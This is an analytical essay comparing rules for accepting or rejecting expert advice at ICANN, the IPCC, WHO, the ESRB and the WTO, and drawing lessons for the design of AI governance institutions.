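Published votes and dissent notes affect how easily a recipient can defend ignoring advice. The recipient's own rules can also make advice harder to reject by requiring more than a simple majority to do so. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) agreed on such a rule in 2016, after a long argument about how much influence governments should have.

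ICANN, a Californian non-profit corporation, coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Its Board has 16 voting directors. Governments have no vote on the Board but advise it through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which had 162 member states in April 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Governmental Advisory Committee (part of ICANN)*. The GAC's members are officials who speak for their governments, so it is closer to the chemicals panel than to the UN's AI Panel.

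### The rule in force

Section 12.2 of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The GAC sends the Board advice on public policy and states whether it is "GAC Consensus Advice". To qualify, it must have full consensus, which the bylaws describe as general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection".
2. If the Board decides to act inconsistently with the advice, it must tell the GAC and give its reasons.
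3. The Board can reject consensus advice only by a vote of at least 60%.
4. The Board and the GAC must then try, in good faith and efficiently, to find a mutually acceptable solution.
5. If they find none, the Board may go ahead, but its final decision must explain why it did not follow the advice.

The Board must consider all GAC advice and explain any departure from it. But the 60% threshold for rejecting advice and the duty to negotiate apply only to consensus advice, so a single formal objection removes both. If members cannot reach consensus, the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) require the chair to pass on the full range of their views.

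ICANN's board can reject advice from its other advisory committees without a supermajority, even advice from the committee of security specialists. An AI institution that copied this arrangement would make it harder for its board to reject advice from governments than advice from scientists. That might be defensible for recommendations that governments would have to carry out, but not for findings.

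The rule has not changed since 2016. The Board quoted it in full in ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), and the amendments it approved in May 2026 concern other parts of the bylaws. *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (Jeffrey, 2026) lists changes to articles 17 and 18, and the Address Supporting Organization (2026) reports a change to article 27.

### Counting the directors

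With all 16 directors present, a simple majority is nine votes, 60% is ten and two thirds is 11. The bylaws count only the directors present at a meeting unless a rule refers to "all Directors". The 60% rule does not, so the number of votes needed can change with attendance.

| Directors present | Simple majority | At least 60% | At least two thirds | Directors who can block a 60% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
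| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The special threshold requires only one more vote than a simple majority when the full Board is present, and no extra votes when ten directors are present. A director who attends but abstains makes rejection harder, because they count toward the total without adding a vote to reject.

The bylaws partly correct for poor attendance. A policy that substantially affects the internet's operation or third parties needs the votes of a majority of all 16 directors, which is nine. Six directors at a meeting of ten could satisfy the 60% rule but could not adopt such a policy. An AI institution could avoid the problem by requiring 60% of all directors.

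### From two thirds to 60%

Supporters of the GAC originally wanted a higher threshold. CircleID's *Bringing a Responsible Closure to the gTLD Implement Process* (2011) argued that the Board should give the GAC's consensus advice the same deference as policy from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). The Board needed about two thirds of its votes to reject GNSO policy that had supermajority support. A joint Board-GAC working group later recommended the same threshold for GAC advice, and an accountability review repeated the recommendation.

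The Board proposed putting the two-thirds threshold into the bylaws in 2014, as the US government was preparing to give up its oversight of ICANN's technical functions. Washington had said it would not accept a government-led replacement. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, called the proposal a "near-mandate" for government advice and urged the United States to abandon the transition if ICANN adopted it. Groups representing non-commercial internet users also opposed giving governments more weight.

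The Board already had to seek a mutually acceptable solution if it decided not to follow GAC advice, an obligation it had to no other advisory committee. The Daily Signal was therefore not quite right to say that governments had no privileged position at the time. Its warning that the GAC might start adopting advice by majority vote was better founded.

The working group that designed ICANN's new accountability rules (CCWG-Accountability) examined this possibility as Stress Test 18. Its *Annex 11* (2016) explains that some GAC members wanted to move away from consensus, and that a simple majority of members could change the rule. Under the GAC's current principles, a change takes two votes, at meetings at least 60 days apart. Each vote requires a simple majority of the members physically present, and a third of the membership is a quorum. With 162 members, a quorum is 54, so as few as 28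 governments could change the rule if only a quorum attended.

A narrow majority of governments could then have adopted advice over the objections of the rest, and the Board would still have had to negotiate over it. The CCWG-Accountability thought the Board should have to negotiate only over differences between ICANN and governments, and should not have to settle disputes among governments.

ICANN solved this by copying the GAC's definition of consensus into its bylaws. The GAC can still change its own decision rule, but advice it adopts by majority will not receive the special protection. An AI institution that gives extra weight to "consensus advice" should define consensus in its own rules. Otherwise, its advisers could lower their standard for consensus and keep the extra weight.

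Several governments objected to having an outside group define consensus for them, and the negotiators considered alternatives. Brazil wanted each advisory committee to choose its own definition. Denmark's representative, Finn Petersen, proposed that the Board would need a two-thirds vote to reject advice with full consensus, but only a simple majority to reject advice that a "very small minority" of members opposed. The Board would have had to negotiate in both cases. A third text, in November 2015, dropped the supermajority.

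| Rule or proposal | Advice covered | Votes to reject, with 16 directors present | Duty to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Any GAC advice | 9 | Yes |
| Brazil | Consensus, as the GAC defines it | 11 | Yes |
| Denmark, upper tier | Full consensus | 11 | Yes |
| Denmark, lower tier | Objections from a very small minority only | 9 | Yes |
| November 2015 compromise | Broad support without significant objection | 9 | Yes |
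| Adopted in 2016 | Full consensus | 10 | Yes |
| Adopted in 2016 | All other GAC advice | 9 | No |

Denmark's lower tier amounts to near-consensus, although it doesn't define "very small minority" with a number. Some negotiators wanted to delete it, but others replied that this would leave the GAC too little flexibility over its own procedures. The November compromise also failed, because the co-chairs of the CCWG-Accountability judged that it had too little support.

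In January 2016 the negotiators were still divided over whether rejecting GAC advice should require two thirds of the Board. An ICANN discussion paper that February questioned the need for two more votes than the existing nine. The negotiators settled on 60%, which required one more vote. In exchange for a special threshold, the GAC accepted a limit on its role in the Empowered Community, a set of ICANN groups that can challenge some Board decisions. When the Board acts largely because of GAC consensus advice, the GAC cannot vote on whether to challenge how the Board carries out that advice. This prevents governments from advising a course of action and then voting to protect it.

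Some dissenters thought the final text discriminated against the GAC, while others thought a committee whose advice had special status should have no vote in the Empowered Community.

### Stronger protection for GNSO policy

The Board still needs more votes to reject some GNSO policy than to reject consensus advice from governments. A supermajority of the GNSO's two-house Council requires either two thirds of the members in each house, or three quarters of one house and a majority of the other. If each house had 12 members, that would mean eight votes in each, or nine in one and seven in the other.

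Under the rules described in ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024), the Board must adopt a policy with this support unless more than two thirds of the directors decide that it is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. Rejection takes 11 votes on a full Board. The Council can also approve a policy with a majority in each house and support from at least three of its four stakeholder groups, but a simple majority of the Board can then reject it.

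The GNSO's supermajority is a form of concurrent majority, because neither house can provide it alone. One reason to give it extra weight is that it shows support from both the companies that must follow a policy and the people who use their services, whereas a GAC consensus shows only that no government objected.

The two rules also differ in what happens when a vote to reject fails. Suppose nine of 16 directors vote to reject a proposal, which is too few under either rule. If the proposal is GNSO policy with supermajority support, the Board must adopt it. The bylaws have no equivalent instruction for GAC advice.

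During the negotiations, Greg Shatan, from ICANN's intellectual property constituency, asked whether advice would become binding if the Board tried to reject it but fell short of the required supermajority, or never voted at all. He asked this in an email discussion titled *Does the proposed change to the GAC Bylaw create a new "mandatory voting requirement"?* (Crocker, 2015). Keith Drazek, another participant, replied that nobody had intended a presumption in favour of GAC advice. The CCWG-Accountability's final recommendation also states that it creates no such presumption.

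In practice, the threshold gives more protection to advice against acting than to advice in favour of it. If the GAC advises against approving a domain, approval would be inconsistent with the advice, so seven directors can prevent it. If the GAC advises the Board to start a new programme, seven directors can prevent a formal rejection, but they do not have the votes to start the programme.

An AI institution would have the same asymmetry. A rule like ICANN's would give more protection to advice to withhold approval from a model than to advice to fund a testing laboratory. The founders may want this, but they should decide it deliberately and write down what happens after a failed vote.

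### .xxx and .amazon

The Board's best-known clash with the GAC came before the 60% rule. ICM Registry had applied to run .xxx, a domain for adult content, and ICANN rejected the application in 2007. An independent review then found that the Board had treated the application inconsistently, according to BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*. The Board reopened it but concluded in December 2010 that approval would conflict with three items of GAC advice.

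CircleID reported that the Board and the GAC held talks in Brussels, where they argued over what counted as a consultation under the bylaws. They held more talks in San Francisco but still did not reach an agreement. On 18 March 2011 the Board approved .xxx by nine votes to three, with four abstentions, and published its reasons for not following the advice.

Nine votes were the minimum for a majority of the 16 directors. Steve Crocker, then the Board's vice-chair, later recalled casting the deciding vote, mainly to avoid setting a precedent by rejecting ICANN's first independent review. Under today's rule, nine votes would have been one too few to reject consensus advice. But the GAC's advice on .xxx might not have qualified as consensus, because its members held different views, and the directors might have voted differently under a higher threshold.

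The Board had the opposite problem with .amazon. The GAC advised that the retailer's applications for the name should not proceed, and the Board accepted this advice in 2014. Amazon sought an independent review. The panel in effect found that the Board had deferred too much to the GAC, and recommended that it promptly re-evaluate the applications and make its own objective judgement about whether well-founded public policy reasons justified refusal.

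In October 2017 the Board asked the GAC for more information about the merits. The Board spent more than a year looking for a solution that would satisfy Amazon and the member states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. In May 2019 it found Amazon's proposed commitments acceptable and let the applications proceed, although governments still had concerns.

A high rejection threshold could make this kind of deference more common, since accepting advice is easier than gathering ten votes against it. The Board must explain why it rejects advice, but it also needs to examine the reasons for advice it accepts. The CCWG-Accountability recommended that every advisory committee give a rationale with its formal advice. Under the current bylaws, the Board must say in a resolution when consensus advice from the GAC was a material factor in its decision. This at least lets outsiders identify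 decisions in which the Board may have deferred too readily.

An AI institution would need similar safeguards. If its board refused to approve a model simply because 40 experts had advised against it, the developer could reasonably ask whether the board had examined the experts' evidence.

### The auction consultation

A more recent dispute shows how the present procedure works. When several applicants want the same new domain, ICANN can hold an auction as a last resort. In June 2023 the GAC advised the Board to avoid such auctions when commercial applicants would be bidding against non-commercial ones, who might have much less money, and suggested drawing lots as one alternative.

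The Board postponed a decision in September 2023. On 8 June 2024 it announced that it intended to take an action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the advice, and opened the consultation that the bylaws require. BTW Media reports that the Board gave three reasons: it would be hard to classify applicants as commercial or non-commercial, the law might restrict drawing lots, and existing policy recommendations kept the auctions.

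The GAC responded that month by asking for a wider discussion before the Board acted. ICANN held two public meetings in August, and the Board and the GAC held their formal consultation call on 3 September. They discussed letting each applicant name a replacement domain in advance. An applicant whose first choice attracted competition could switch to the replacement and avoid the auction.

In October the Board proposed letting applicants switch to replacement names and banning private deals between competing applicants. Auctions would remain for cases where nobody switched. On 13 December the GAC called the use of replacement names "a mutually acceptable solution". In January 2025 the Board rejected the GAC's original advice and adopted its own proposal instead.

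The consultation also eased one of Shatan's fears, that the new wording would force the Board to reject advice formally before it could negotiate, making the talks more adversarial. The Board opened the consultation by announcing what it intended to do, and rejected the advice only after the GAC had accepted a compromise.

The process took 19 months, including more than seven months of formal consultation. The result may well have been better than either side's first proposal, because poorer applicants gained a way to avoid an auction without ICANN having to classify anyone. But an AI institution could not wait 19 months to decide on advice about a particular model.

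Part of the delay was possible because the bylaws set no deadline for the Board to accept or reject GAC advice. They do set one for reviews of the internet's core naming functions, where some recommendations are treated as rejected if the Board does not act within 45 days. A deadline matters at least as much as a threshold, because a board with no deadline can put off unwelcome advice indefinitely without finding the ten votes needed to reject it.

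### How often the Board rejects advice

Formal rejection appears to be rare. In December 2015 Crocker, by then the Board's chair, could remember only two cases, .xxx and the Board's 2008 decision to go ahead with its programme for new domains. He had doubts about both, and in the second case he was not sure that the GAC had formally advised against the decision. Steve DelBianco, another participant in the email discussion, knew of no case in which the Board had voted specifically to approve or reject GAC advice.

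The auction decision of January 2025 is a clear formal rejection under the 60% rule, but the GAC had already agreed to the substitute. None of these cases shows the Board using a 60% vote to override governments that still insisted on their consensus advice, so the threshold has had little direct testing.

It would be difficult to count rejections exactly, even with ICANN's public register of GAC advice. BTW Media points out that the Board may "accept" advice in principle but attach conditions to carrying it out, and that an item may be "closed" because the Board has replied, whether or not it did what the GAC wanted. The auction advice could count as a rejection, because the Board turned down the original request, or as a partial success for the GAC, because the Board changed its plan. BTW Media recommends that ICANN publish the vote, the reasons and any changes for each item.

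Rejections may be rare because the Board found most advice persuasive, or because it dropped plans it did not expect ten directors to support, so a low number does not show that the rule has little effect. Crocker thought the Board should consult informally whenever it could foresee a conflict, which would also keep many disagreements from reaching a vote.

### Is the rule a hidden veto?

Critics of the rule can point out that governments can get their way without winning a Board vote. If the GAC gives consensus advice against a proposal, governments need only seven of the 16 directors to vote against rejecting the advice or abstain. BTW Media adds that rejecting advice creates difficulties well before a vote. Staff have to prepare for a consultation, other decisions may have to wait, and governments that lose can still regulate domain companies under their own laws. The Board might reasonably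 abandon a proposal to avoid these difficulties, and no record would show that the GAC had blocked it.

Under ICANN's bylaws, ten directors can reject governments' advice and proceed if negotiations fail, so governments do not have a veto. On a full Board, that threshold is only one vote more than a simple majority, but the duty to negotiate can delay a decision by months. Most of the pressure on the Board probably comes from that duty and from governments' power outside ICANN, and it would remain if the threshold returned to a simple majority.

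Defenders of the rule also reply that any one government can remove the supermajority protection by objecting. If all 162 members attended and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a draft, only about one draft in five would draw no objection. Negotiating the wording improves those odds but can make the advice vaguer, which makes it easier for the Board to satisfy the advice without doing what its supporters intended.

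This reply shows that the GAC will often fail to obtain protection for its advice, but not that the Board can freely reject advice that is protected. The reply also depends on the GAC keeping its present practice. The CCWG-Accountability accepted that the GAC could change how it handles objections, for instance by preventing one country from maintaining an objection that no other country supports. The GAC would still have to confirm to the Board that there was no formal objection. The GAC's current principles contain no such restriction, but adopting one would bring the rule close to near-consensus without changing ICANN's bylaws.

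A single objection removes both the supermajority requirement and the Board's duty to negotiate with the GAC, and further objections have no additional procedural effect. A government that wants to weaken a piece of advice therefore doesn't need to persuade any others. On an AI advisory body made up of governments, the country that hosts a leading developer could remove these protections from any advice about that company by objecting alone.

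Denmark's lower tier would have reduced this incentive. A lone objector could have lowered the rejection threshold from 11 votes to nine, but the Board would still have had to negotiate. An AI institution could adopt the same idea but replace "very small minority" with a number, such as at most two objections on a body of 40. The host country would then need two allies to free the board from its duty to negotiate.

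## Other rules for accepting or rejecting advice

ICANN's directors need ten votes out of 16 to reject consensus advice from governments. Under other rules, one objection may stop advice, or every member of the recipient body may have to agree to reject it. The table starts with the arrangement under which advice fails most easily.

| Arrangement | Example | Opposition needed before advice fails |
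|---|---|---|
| Every member must accept the text | IPCC summaries for policymakers | In practice, one of 195 governments |
| One official decides | World Health Organization (WHO) emergency declarations | The Director-General |
| Comply or explain | European Systemic Risk Board | The authority addressed, which must give reasons |
| Supermajority to reject | ICANN | At least 60% of the Board |
| Reverse consensus | WTO dispute reports | Every member present, including the side that won |

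The percentage of a recipient's members who must agree to reject advice can be a poor measure of how hard rejection is. When one official decides alone, that percentage is 100%, but rejection is still easy because the official has nobody else to persuade.

### One objection: the IPCC's summaries

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and governments endorse them at one of three levels. The strictest is "approval", in which governments discuss and agree the text line by line (IPCC, 2013). It applies to the summary for policymakers, the short section at the front of each report. "Adoption" is done section by section and applies to the longer part of the synthesis report, which draws the other reports together. "Acceptance" applies to the full chapters and means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording.

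Before the approval session, experts and governments review the summary together, and governments then send written comments on a revised draft. Even after these steps, the procedures allow five to seven working days to approve the synthesis report's summary of five to ten pages and adopt its longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

The number of governments helps explain why it takes so long. If each of the 195 governments independently objected to only one sentence in a thousand, about 27 of the sentences in a 150-sentence summary would still draw at least one objection.

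The authors attend the session and can tell delegates when a proposed wording would misstate the evidence. Under the procedures, approval means that the summary is consistent with the full report, and delegates should consult the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, to confirm this. The authors can therefore argue strongly against a false sentence but have little basis for opposing an omission, because a summary can be consistent with a chapter and still leave out its most awkward result.

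Lead authors remain responsible for their chapters, but after governments accept the chapters, the authors may have to change them to match the summary. They must list those changes in writing, so readers can check whether the negotiation over the summary altered the science behind it.

### What happens if governments cannot agree

Principle 10 of the rules governing the work of the IPCC (2013) requires members to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they judge consensus impossible on a procedural question, they decide the question under the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for voting. If they judge it impossible on a report, they must explain differing views and record them on request. Scientific differences go in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the session.

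IPCC lead authors must also record views that are scientifically or technically valid, even if they cannot be reconciled with the consensus, according to slides by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.

Read literally, Principle 10 might let governments approve a summary with a dissent note attached. But it does not specify whether they may approve a text while one of them still objects, and in practice they negotiate until none does. It also leaves members to judge whether consensus is impossible, so a government that wants to keep its veto can insist that agreement is still possible.

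An IPCC review paper (2026) records that Şiir Kılkış, a member of the IPCC's Bureau, its elected group of scientific officers, asked governments to plan for what happens if an approval session ends without consensus. She called the lack of a plan "a void in the principles and procedures". The Bureau did not include her suggestion in its list of 12 priority topics, and governments then postponed the whole review.

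The IPCC also has a quicker kind of publication, the technical paper, which draws on reports it has already published. Experts and governments review a draft at the same time, and governments then review a revised version, with at least four weeks for each round. The authors finish the paper in consultation with the Bureau, and governments do not approve it. If the paper does not adequately reflect a differing view in a government's comments, the Bureau can have that view added in a footnote. An AI panel could copy this procedure for urgent briefs, since it lets governments comment without letting any of them stop publication.

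### What approval changes

Line-by-line approval can let governments remove much of a text. In 2014, governments negotiated the summary of a report on ways to limit climate change, including a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a coordinating lead author of the chapter behind that section, complained in a letter to the session's scientific leaders that governments had deleted almost 75% of the section's text. He said delegates would accept only wording that made no government uncomfortable. Governments also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The deleted material stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see it.

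But government review and approval generally made IPCC summaries longer, according to *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016), which compared successive drafts with the approved versions. Delegates may still cut the few passages that affect their negotiating positions while adding explanations and qualifications throughout a summary, and a word count would hide those cuts.

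In return, governments are supposed to find it hard to disown a text they have approved. This has not always worked. Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C. Later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented the annual UN climate conference from officially recognising the report. According to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, they were concerned that the collective approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal.

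For an AI panel, the 2014 session is the more worrying precedent. A summary of the evidence on AI and cyberattacks, for example, would have to satisfy the governments that run offensive cyber programmes. Any of them could ask for a shorter paragraph without disputing the evidence.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The consensus rule can also delay the IPCC's advice before there is a summary to approve. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments have still not agreed when its three main reports should come out. In the previous six assessments, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree on the timing, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

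The argument is mainly about the *global stocktake*, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that ends at a UN conference in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) lists eight countries that favoured publishing two of the reports in 2029: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. Kenya and China have also asked for more time.

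The IPCC's consensus rule gives governments the same veto whether they want more time to take part or want to delay the work. Those asking for a slower timetable say that scientists and officials in poorer countries need longer to publish research and review drafts. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says in Reuters's *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very fast process would not be inclusive. A long-time IPCC contributor argues in Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) that several governments are deliberately using the consensus rule to slow the process. Kari de Pryck, who studies environmental institutions at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

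Governments met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026 and failed to agree for the sixth session running. They did reduce seven possible timetables to four, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
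| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the November conference. Option 2 would miss it with one report and option 3 with two.

Governments at the meeting also failed to agree on a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session called the result a "serious funding crisis" for the IPCC. Skea suspended the session, and governments resumed it online on 1 December.

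Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that early on 4 December the IPCC's member countries agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the AR7 timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The budget is about 10 million Swiss francs. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said that opponents of the 2028 dates had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They dropped this proposal when countries from five continents opposed it and China joined the majority. The consensus rule was the same in December as in October, but the opponents had fewer allies and the money was due to run out.

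The IPCC said in a press release that work could continue on all the planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

By postponing the decision until March, governments may have made the slower timetable more likely without agreeing to it. Until now the scientists have been able to work year by year, on a schedule that allows publication in 2028. But the options require different meetings and review periods during 2027, and Skea had warned that the 2028 dates would be possible only if governments chose them before the end of 2026.

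The dates look like a procedural matter, so Principle 10 might allow a vote on them, but governments have kept seeking consensus. Founders of an AI body can avoid this problem by including a publication date in the founding text that applies unless members agree on another. The founding resolution of the UN's AI Panel already sets a schedule by requiring a report every year.

### One official decides: the mpox emergency

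The World Health Organization's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which in 2022 was the organisation's highest level of alert. Under the *International Health Regulations*, the Director-General first consults a committee of experts but makes the decision alone. The Director-General must also weigh the scientific evidence, information from affected countries, and the risks to health and to international travel. Governments then receive the committee's views along with the decision.

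In June 2022 the committee considered an outbreak of mpox, then known as monkeypox, that had spread to many countries where the disease was previously rare. It advised against declaring an emergency. According to WHO, the committee reached this advice by consensus even though a few members had different views.

The committee met again on 21 July and could not reach a consensus. Nine members reportedly opposed a declaration and six supported it. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

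Tedros could not have made the declaration if the majority's view had been binding, and a rule requiring full consensus would have left him with no advice. Instead, he received reasons from both sides, and WHO published them.

Members who favoured a declaration pointed to rising case numbers and expected the disease to spread to more groups. They also thought a declaration would help raise money and coordinate the response. Members who opposed it noted that most cases were mild and that nearly all were among men who have sex with men. They feared a declaration would increase stigma and create demand for scarce vaccines among people at little risk.

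Publishing the experts' split made clear that the decision was Tedros's own. If WHO had published only the declaration, many people would have assumed that the experts had recommended it, and he could have let them share the blame for a mistake. It also showed health ministries that much of the disagreement was about what a declaration would achieve. A ministry that worried mainly about stigma could accept the declaration and design its response to reduce that risk.

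One drawback of making the split public was that anyone who thought the declaration was an overreaction could point out that most of the experts had opposed it. It is hard to know whether this slowed governments' responses, since nobody can observe the same outbreak with the split kept secret.

For AI, this arrangement suits urgent decisions, such as whether to warn governments about a model that has escaped its developer's control. Tedros acted two days after the committee met, while ICANN's Board took 19 months over the GAC's advice on auctions. But a careless official could dismiss good advice just as quickly. The main protection is that governments see the committee's views, so an AI body with a single recipient should publish its advice and reasons itself rather than rely on the recipient to do so.

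### Comply or explain: the European Systemic Risk Board

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It sends non-binding warnings and recommendations to governments, financial supervisors and EU institutions, which may reject its recommendations if they justify doing so.

Under Regulation 1092/2010, a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) includes a deadline for a response. The authority that receives it must tell the ESRB and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, what it has done, or give an adequate justification for doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council. If the recommendation is public, the European Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to discuss the matter.

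The ESRB's General Board, made up largely of central bank governors, decides most matters by a simple majority of the voting members present. It needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or to publish a recommendation or warning. If 37 members vote, 19 can issue a confidential warning, but publishing it or adopting a recommendation takes 25. Thirteen members can therefore block the publication of a warning, but they can't stop the Board from sending it to the authority concerned.

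The separate vote on publication makes sense because a public warning that one country's banks are in trouble might start the panic that the ESRB wants to prevent. An AI panel would face a similar problem if it discovered a way to remove a widely used model's safeguards. A majority could warn the developer and its regulator immediately, and the panel could publish the warning later with broader support.

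The ESRB can increase pressure in stages. In 2016 it issued public warnings asking eight countries to pay attention to risks in their housing markets. In 2019 it issued recommendations to six of them (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden), asking them to act or explain why they had not.

A comply-or-explain rule sets the high voting threshold for the advisers instead of the recipient. Two thirds of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) must support a recommendation, but a government needs no special majority to reject it. The government must instead give reasons that others can examine, which is easy if the recommendation was poor but embarrassing if it was really responding to pressure from a local industry.

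An authority that rejects a recommendation can send a page of empty phrases as its explanation, so somebody has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. The ESRB judges explanations itself, although it also wrote the recommendations. An AI panel that did the same could have the difficulty that the ozone panel's methyl bromide committee has with appeals against its own work. To avoid this, the AI panel could ask reviewers who had no part in the recommendation to assess the replies, and publish the replies and assessments together.

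A comply-or-explain rule also depends on a law or agreement that requires an answer. The ESRB has such a law because the EU can legislate for its members. A body created by a UN General Assembly resolution could only request an answer.

### Everyone must agree to reject: WTO dispute reports

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case and reports to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member. The panel's findings are formally only recommendations, but the Dispute Settlement Body must adopt the report unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. Rejection would therefore require the agreement of the government that won the case, and members have never rejected a report in this way.

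Before 1995, a trade dispute report could be adopted only by consensus, so the losing government could block a report against itself. Since then, a report has been adopted unless there is a consensus to reject it, so the winning government can prevent its rejection. The reports had been close to advice, but the change made them close to court judgments, because a government that loses and does not comply may face authorised trade retaliation.

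The WTO also set up a seven-person Appellate Body to hear appeals on points of law. Members could reject its reports only if they all agreed to do so (reverse consensus), but they appointed its judges by ordinary consensus. A single government could therefore block the appointment of new judges, even though it could not block a report.

From 2017, the United States blocked every new appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body. Successive administrations had complained that the body was exceeding its powers, for example by treating its earlier decisions as precedents. Each appeal needs three judges, and on 11 December 2019 only one was left, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new cases.

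This undermined the protection for panel reports too. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Losing governments thus regained much of the veto they lost in 1995. In 2020 the EU, China and some other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the agreement binds only governments that join it.

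Reverse consensus may have contributed to the breakdown. Members who think a ruling is wrong can in theory adopt an authoritative interpretation of the trade rules, but that takes three quarters of the membership. The United States had no practical way to overturn rulings it disliked, and it used the one veto it did have, which was over appointments to the Appellate Body. It might have blocked appointments even if rulings had been easier to reject, since its complaints were about the Appellate Body's whole approach. But a rule that makes rejection almost impossible gives an unhappy government more reason to attack the institution.

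An AI body that prevents a single objection from blocking its advice should give its appointments and budget the same protection. The UN's AI Panel already has some protection, because the General Assembly could appoint its members by vote over American opposition. The IPCC has less because it decides by consensus. An attempt to limit its work through a partial budget failed in December, but it could have succeeded if one government had held out.

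### Who answers for the decision

A higher threshold for rejecting advice makes it harder for a recipient to ignore the advice for bad reasons, but also harder to say who is responsible for the result.

Suppose a board of 15 directors licenses advanced AI models, and its advisers recommend refusing a licence. Eight directors study the evidence and conclude that the advisers are wrong. If a simple majority can reject the advice, the company gets its licence, and those eight answer for any harm that follows. If rejection takes 60%, or nine votes, the board must refuse the licence even though most directors would have granted it. The eight can then say they lacked the votes, the other seven that they followed expert advice, and the advisers that they only advised. Under reverse consensus, the same could happen with 14 directors in favour of the licence and one against.

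Supporters of a high threshold can reply that boards are not always trustworthy. Directors may depend on the companies they regulate or the governments that host them, and it is harder to win over nine directors than eight. The extra protection matters most when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A wrongly refused licence can be granted six months later, but a dangerous model may be impossible to recall after its release.

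A low threshold for rejecting advice does not guarantee that readers can hold anyone responsible, because they need to know who rejected the advice and why. At the IPCC, one government can have a sentence removed, and the published summary will not show which government it was or what the sentence said.

The WHO and ESRB arrangements do better on this point because the person or authority with the power to act keeps it, and rejecting advice leaves a record. They offer less protection against a recipient who does not mind criticism. That weakness seems acceptable for most policy recommendations on AI, because such decisions involve costs, jobs and national security as well as scientific evidence, and advisers usually have no mandate to settle the non-scientific questions. Requiring a supermajority to reject advice is easier to justify for a narrow class of advice, such as a hold on a release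 with a fixed expiry date for the hold.

### Recipients without a governing board

A rejection threshold requires a fixed group of voters, an occasion on which they vote, and a consequence if the vote falls short. ICANN has its Board for this, and the WTO has its Dispute Settlement Body. Oweke points out that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides on rules and reports. The UN's AI Panel has no such plenary, and its findings do not need UN approval.

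Founders who admired ICANN's rule might want to let the General Assembly reject a Panel report only with 60% of the votes, or 116 if all 193 states voted. Governments have no power to reject the report at present, so a rule meant to protect it would give them that power. Even a failed vote could damage the report's standing. If 100 states voted to reject it and 93 voted to keep it, the report would stand, but critics could say that most of the world's governments opposed it.

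A supermajority threshold also does not help when recipients act separately, because a ministry in one country and a regulator in another can each ignore the same finding without making a joint decision. The General Assembly could instead invite each government to state in writing, within 90 days, which of the Panel's main findings it disputes and on what evidence. The UN could then publish the replies and list the governments that did not reply.

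## How decision rules behave when members want different things

A government that hosts a leading AI developer can agree with its neighbours about how dangerous a model is and still want weaker advice about it. Better evidence will not end this kind of disagreement, so the decision rule largely determines who gets their way.

Under full consensus, a member who gains from delay can demand large concessions in return for agreeing. Suppose ten governments are discussing a common format for reporting AI incidents. Nine would each gain the equivalent of $10 million a year from it, and the tenth would gain nothing. The tenth can ask for concessions worth almost $90 million a year, and the other nine would still be slightly better off than without an agreement. The tenth is also under less pressure to settle, because each month of delay costs the nine a total of $7.5 million and the tenth nothing.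 Economists call this *holdout bargaining*. It is hard to tell a holdout from a government with a genuine objection, because both have a reason to describe the harm as serious.

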